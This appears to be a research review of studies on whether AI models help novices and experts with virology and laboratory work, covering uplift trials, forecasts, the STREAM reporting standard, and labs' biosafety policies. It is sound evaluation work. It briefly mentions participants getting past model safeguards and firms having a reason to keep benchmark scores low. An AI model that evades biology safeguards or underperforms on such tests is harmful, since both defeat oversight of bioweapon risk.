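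The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI, above the expert average, and 5.1% without it. Novices with AI beat the expert baseline on three of the four sets that had one. This comparison favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on VCT and similar sets. The AI group did not do better on a long virology design task, where people scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the advantage of AI.

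The study also rests on fewer people than its total number of participants suggests. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, switching between AI and no AI from one question to the next. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls both February studies RCTs, but these ten people alternated in a fixed order rather than being randomly assigned. Alternating does let each person be compared with themselves. The effect is so large that the design is unlikely to have created all of it, but ten people are a small sample for estimating how much AI helps novices in general.

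Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and they infer that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. A lack of complaints is weak evidence for this, particularly because the participants were answering test questions, not asking for help with an attack.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies mostly used models from the first half of 2025, so better AI does not explain the difference. Low statistical power in the laboratory trial does not fully explain it either, because the 3.4-fold increase in accuracy is above the range that Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical laboratory task.

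The most important difference is probably what people have to do with a model's answer. On a written question, they can submit it. About 80% of the people with AI in the computer-based study asked a model for the answer outright at least once, and models working alone often scored higher than people using them. On the molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. A study like this comes close to measuring the model's own ability, minus what users lose by choosing the wrong answer from it. In a laboratory, people have to carry out the advice, notice what went wrong and describe it well enough to get more help before they have anything to submit.

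Zhang and colleagues also scored each question separately, whereas someone in the Active Site trial who completed only two of the three core tasks counted as a failure on the main outcome. Modest help with each task can be very hard to detect in an outcome that requires completing all three.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That fits both results, but the models in the laboratory trial were bad at choosing DNA fragments and materials for cloning, which is desk work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analyzed the trial's transcripts for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

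This makes the null result less reassuring about current models. A newer model can correct bad advice about materials, even though it can't improve a novice's manual skill. In Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison, a 2026 model recommends the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones, and the accuracy of advice rises over that period. They reanalyzed old transcripts rather than running a new trial, so their results can't show how many novices would succeed with the better advice.

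### What forecasters expected

Neither study measures the risk of an attack or an outbreak, so researchers have had to ask people to judge how test results relate to that risk. In the 2025 forecasting study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched a team of top virologists on VCT. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but SecureBio's tests indicated that o3 had done so by April 2025. The fivefold increase depended on the experts' guesses about how well test scores predict performance in real work, and the Active Site trial offered a way to check such guesses.

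The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was for 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

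Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it, while superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain. The virologists' biggest mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do without AI. Their medians imply that AI would make novices about a third more likely to succeed, a smaller effect than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians.

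Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question covered accidents as well as attacks, and counted any outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The shift was small compared with the original disagreement, since the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues say the range was notably narrower in the second survey.

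The forecasters also estimated outbreak risk under possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 0.3% if AI made no such difference. A fivefold uplift in a laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate, whereas in the earlier study a high score on a written test multiplied the experts' estimate by five. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, which may explain some of this gap. But a written test is weaker evidence than a laboratory trial, so it is odd that it had the larger effect, and this is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

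After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, which would be very slow progress. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. If the better advice from 2026 models carries over to the laboratory even partly, 7% could be too low.

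## What better evidence would require, and how labs and researchers have replied

### The trial Righetti wanted in 2024

The "gold standard" trial Righetti described in Planned Obsolescence was much more realistic than the one he later helped to run. A large group of non-experts would each try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each person would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage, and anyone who succeeded would win a lot of money. They would have to find and adapt a method, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks and teach themselves the manual skills.

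Active Site's participants, by contrast, worked on separate tasks in a well-equipped laboratory that supplied the materials. In the full version, $50,000 budgets for 153 participants would alone come to about $7.7 million, four times what the Active Site trial cost. The full version would also be risky, so Righetti suggested that the organisers could choose a virus they knew to be defective, have an expert watch and step in, and give the most dangerous steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement. Each change would make the trial less like a real attack, which sceptics could object to. Righetti accepted this as a drawback of working backwards from an ideal test.

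He also wanted people to agree in advance on tests hard enough that passing them would clearly justify action. He didn't know what the success level should be, and asked whether 5% of participants succeeding would be alarming enough to justify drastic measures, or 50%. OpenAI had faced the same problem in an early study of written tasks. Its researchers treated an expert's mark of at least 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, but said they had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily.

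The Active Site trial only partly met this demand. Its researchers registered their main outcome beforehand, but that doesn't commit a company or a government to act on the result. Writing for METR, Righetti says the trial at least established how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. He says a future result, such as an uplift of 15 percentage points, would now be easier to interpret. Added to the internet group's 6.6%, that uplift would mean about 22% of people completing the core tasks. He does not say what anyone should do in response to such a result.

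### STREAM

In August 2025 McCaslin, Righetti and their colleagues addressed the smaller problem of how little companies disclose about the tests they already run. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and produced a checklist with a three-page template that developers can fill in. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has six categories.

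| Category | What a model report should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat the test relates to, any results that would rule a worrying ability in or out, and a sample question with a response |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, where the grading criteria came from, who or what graded the answers, and checks on the grading |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation methods |
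| Model performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human baseline and what the company used instead |
| Results interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and notable disagreements |

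Several of these items match Righetti's complaints about o1-preview. If a company has to state which score would rule out danger, it can't easily publish a middling score and let readers assume it is reassuring. STREAM's items on expert baselines cover who the experts were, how the company recruited them, how well they scored, what the company did to get their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's.

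The last category comes closest to the advance agreement Righetti wanted in 2024. A company should say what evidence would falsify its conclusion and whether it registered those conditions beforehand. This only requires disclosure, so a company that did not register them can meet the requirement by saying so.

Some details of a biology test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. Readers would still be unable to check the details themselves, but they would no longer have to rely on the company alone. An outside reviewer could also have settled the confusion over Anthropic's 125% threshold by confirming the range of possible scores without publishing the marking scheme.

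STREAM grades how well developers report a test, not how good the test is. A developer could run WMDP, document every step, get full marks, and learn very little about whether a novice could make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues say that judging the test itself is outside the standard's scope. They compare STREAM to the reporting guidelines for clinical trials, which don't fix a badly designed trial but make its flaws easier to see.

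### A trial every six months

After running the Active Site trial, Righetti saw time as a practical obstacle to better evidence. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but a rigorous trial takes many weeks. Four new frontier models came out during his trial.

In the METR post he therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each covering several models, rather than a trial of every model. Companies would still run benchmarks on every release, and the trials would help interpret the scores. The plan depends on being able to reverse a decision. If a trial finds that a company's safeguards are too weak, the company can tighten them on a model it still controls, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded. A few months of somewhat higher risk before the fix may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

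Cost is a smaller obstacle to running trials than it seems. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti estimates that two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. This comparison slightly understates the relative cost of trials, because a company can rerun a benchmark cheaply, whereas a second trial needs new participants and another eight weeks in the laboratory. Righetti replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark soon becomes unable to show that models fall short of experts. Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could share. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

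Statistical power could be a more serious problem than either. The Active Site trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and repeating it twice a year at the same size would mostly produce more ambiguous results unless AI's effect had become large. Righetti notes that it is easy to give participants an extra model, but that doesn't show which model helped them. Larger groups would help, as would tasks that more people can finish, though results from easier tasks are less convincing.

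Righetti's other main lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. He separates the date when a company must start developing a safeguard from the date when it must work reliably. Classifiers that block dangerous biology answers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for a worrying result will be late. Using them early also gives the company time to reduce false alarms, which fits Anthropic's later experience. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system hands a question to a less capable model, by about 85% in its own testing. Many of those questions had been harmless.

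### The case for benchmarks

SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test, has defended benchmarks against the complaint that they don't measure the real obstacles to making a weapon. Its paper *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, evaluations, real-world uplift studies, and incidents or near-misses. The paper places the field on the second tier and approaching the third. SecureBio considers only one uplift study so far, Active Site's, to be large enough.

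The main defence of benchmarks is that they are cheaper and faster than trials. By SecureBio's estimate, a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on a new model, while a trial with enough participants costs millions. Righetti's figure for LAB-Bench is far above that range, so benchmarks may not save money on development, though they do so much more reliably on repeat tests. SecureBio adds that benchmarks can serve as rule-out tests.

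SecureBio acknowledges that benchmark scores have weaknesses. Once scores trigger rules, a company has a reason to keep them low even as its models' underlying ability grows. Answers can leak into training data and inflate scores. Models can also become much more useful quite suddenly, without their benchmark scores predicting when, as happened with coding agents.

Its most interesting proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate whether a vaccine protects people. Researchers would record how participants in a trial used AI and identify where its advice helped or failed. They would then find benchmark questions that cover the same problems, or write new ones. If a newer model answers those questions correctly, there is some reason to expect it to help people more in the laboratory. They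 would also check whether differences between models in a trial match the differences in their benchmark scores.

Rodriguez and colleagues did something like the first part when they went through the Active Site transcripts. The second part needs trials that find different amounts of uplift from different models, because nobody can calibrate a benchmark against a single null result, especially when the participants could switch between models. Righetti proposes trials every six months for much the same purpose, and these would slowly supply the missing data.

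SecureBio and Righetti both think that trials are the strongest evidence short of an actual incident, that a model's failure on a benchmark is informative only with good elicitation, and that trials and benchmarks should be used together. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat trials perhaps once a year, while Righetti's figure is twice a year. Their more important difference is over how much proof to ask for. In 2024 Righetti was looking for a test strong enough to justify extremely costly measures. SecureBio stresses that wrongly ruling out a danger does far more harm than a false alarm, and thinks decision-makers will have to accept more uncertainty than drug regulators do. It says people who dismiss evaluations wholesale are asking for evidence the field doesn't have the resources to produce. That doesn't describe Righetti, who wants companies to keep running benchmarks between trials,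 and SecureBio doesn't name him or Ho and Berg.

A reader commenting on SecureBio's post pointed out that if a trial shows uplift from one model, the finding stays valid as models improve, because more capable successors presumably give uplift too. The question then becomes whether the safeguards hold. Only a null result goes out of date, so regular trials would matter most until one found a clear effect. The same reader suggested a cheaper study in which people with and without AI write a laboratory protocol and a trusted practitioner then tries it. This would catch bad advice about methods and materials, but it would not test the writer's hand skills.

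### Novices or experts

The trials so far have mostly measured how much models help novices, who may be the wrong group to focus on. Experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so a model will probably be useful to them first. By the time it can guide a beginner through a whole project, it may have been helping trained people past particular obstacles for years. Past cases also point to trained people. Members with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. SecureBio likewise guesses that the first offenders will be people who were already almost capable and got a little extra help.

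Novices are a concern because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. That is 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, an expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice, which is quite possible for a task at which almost every novice would fail. The calculation also leaves out the many people in between, such as those with a biology degree and some laboratory experience, whom AI may help most.

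Righetti agrees that expert uplift needs studying and wants researchers to start piloting designs now. He expects this to be much harder than studying novices, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the findings could be dangerous. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do. To account for this, researchers could give each expert two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare each expert's two results, but equally hard tasks are difficult to find.

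In a recent paper, *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents are blurring the division between language models that help novices and specialised biological AI tools that help experts, and that developers should test how the two interact. A trial of beginners at a laboratory bench would not test that interaction.

The best recent evidence on whether models help experts is suggestive at most. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On four tests of biological knowledge, one version outscored essentially every human expert who had taken them, with 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Three scientists then spent about 22 hours talking with the models. The models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical details, which SecureBio thought would make them less useful to novices.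 But SecureBio concluded that help with sophisticated planning by experts remained a critical concern, because an experienced person might need only high-level direction. That was the testers' judgement, and nobody measured how experts performed with and without the model.

### What the labs now say

Anthropic described much the same problem as Righetti when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had also supported an extensive wet-lab trial, probably Active Site's, and found the results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

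Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It turned on its own safeguards as a precaution, but found that ambiguous evidence made a weak case to others, much as Righetti had predicted.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, went further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He wrote that more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. The gold-standard trial has this problem too, because a test hard enough to convince everyone might come back positive only after less convincing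 tests should have prompted action.

Anthropic's announcement is relevant to the criticisms but isn't a reply to them, as it mentions neither Righetti nor Ho and Berg. It isn't clear that any lab has answered any of them by name.

Righetti wanted tests to be agreed in advance, but Anthropic has moved away from this. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company writes that it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead, and acknowledges that they may disagree about what counts as a good one. This is realistic given how quickly models have saturated tests, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice if a company lowers its standard after seeing the results.

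The policy has two biology thresholds. The lower one is for models that could help novices. The higher one is for models that could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, so that a well-resourced team would not have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic already treats several models as having reached the lower threshold, and OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High". These two companies therefore no longer need a novice trial to decide whether to turn safeguards on, though a trial could show whether the safeguards are stricter than necessary. Their next big decision is whether a model could replace experts, and the evidence is weakest there.

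Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence to make that decision. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming, two uplift trials, a set of automated tests for the lower threshold and a single automated test for the higher one. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of that report, the company now puts less emphasis on results that rule an ability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

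*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have reached the higher threshold. But the reviewers thought the decision depended too much on the subjective judgements of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. On one automated design task, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with a bigger budget. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although it had let third parties examine an early version of the model for other dangers.

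In November Anthropic released the next version under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The company again judged the model to be below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.
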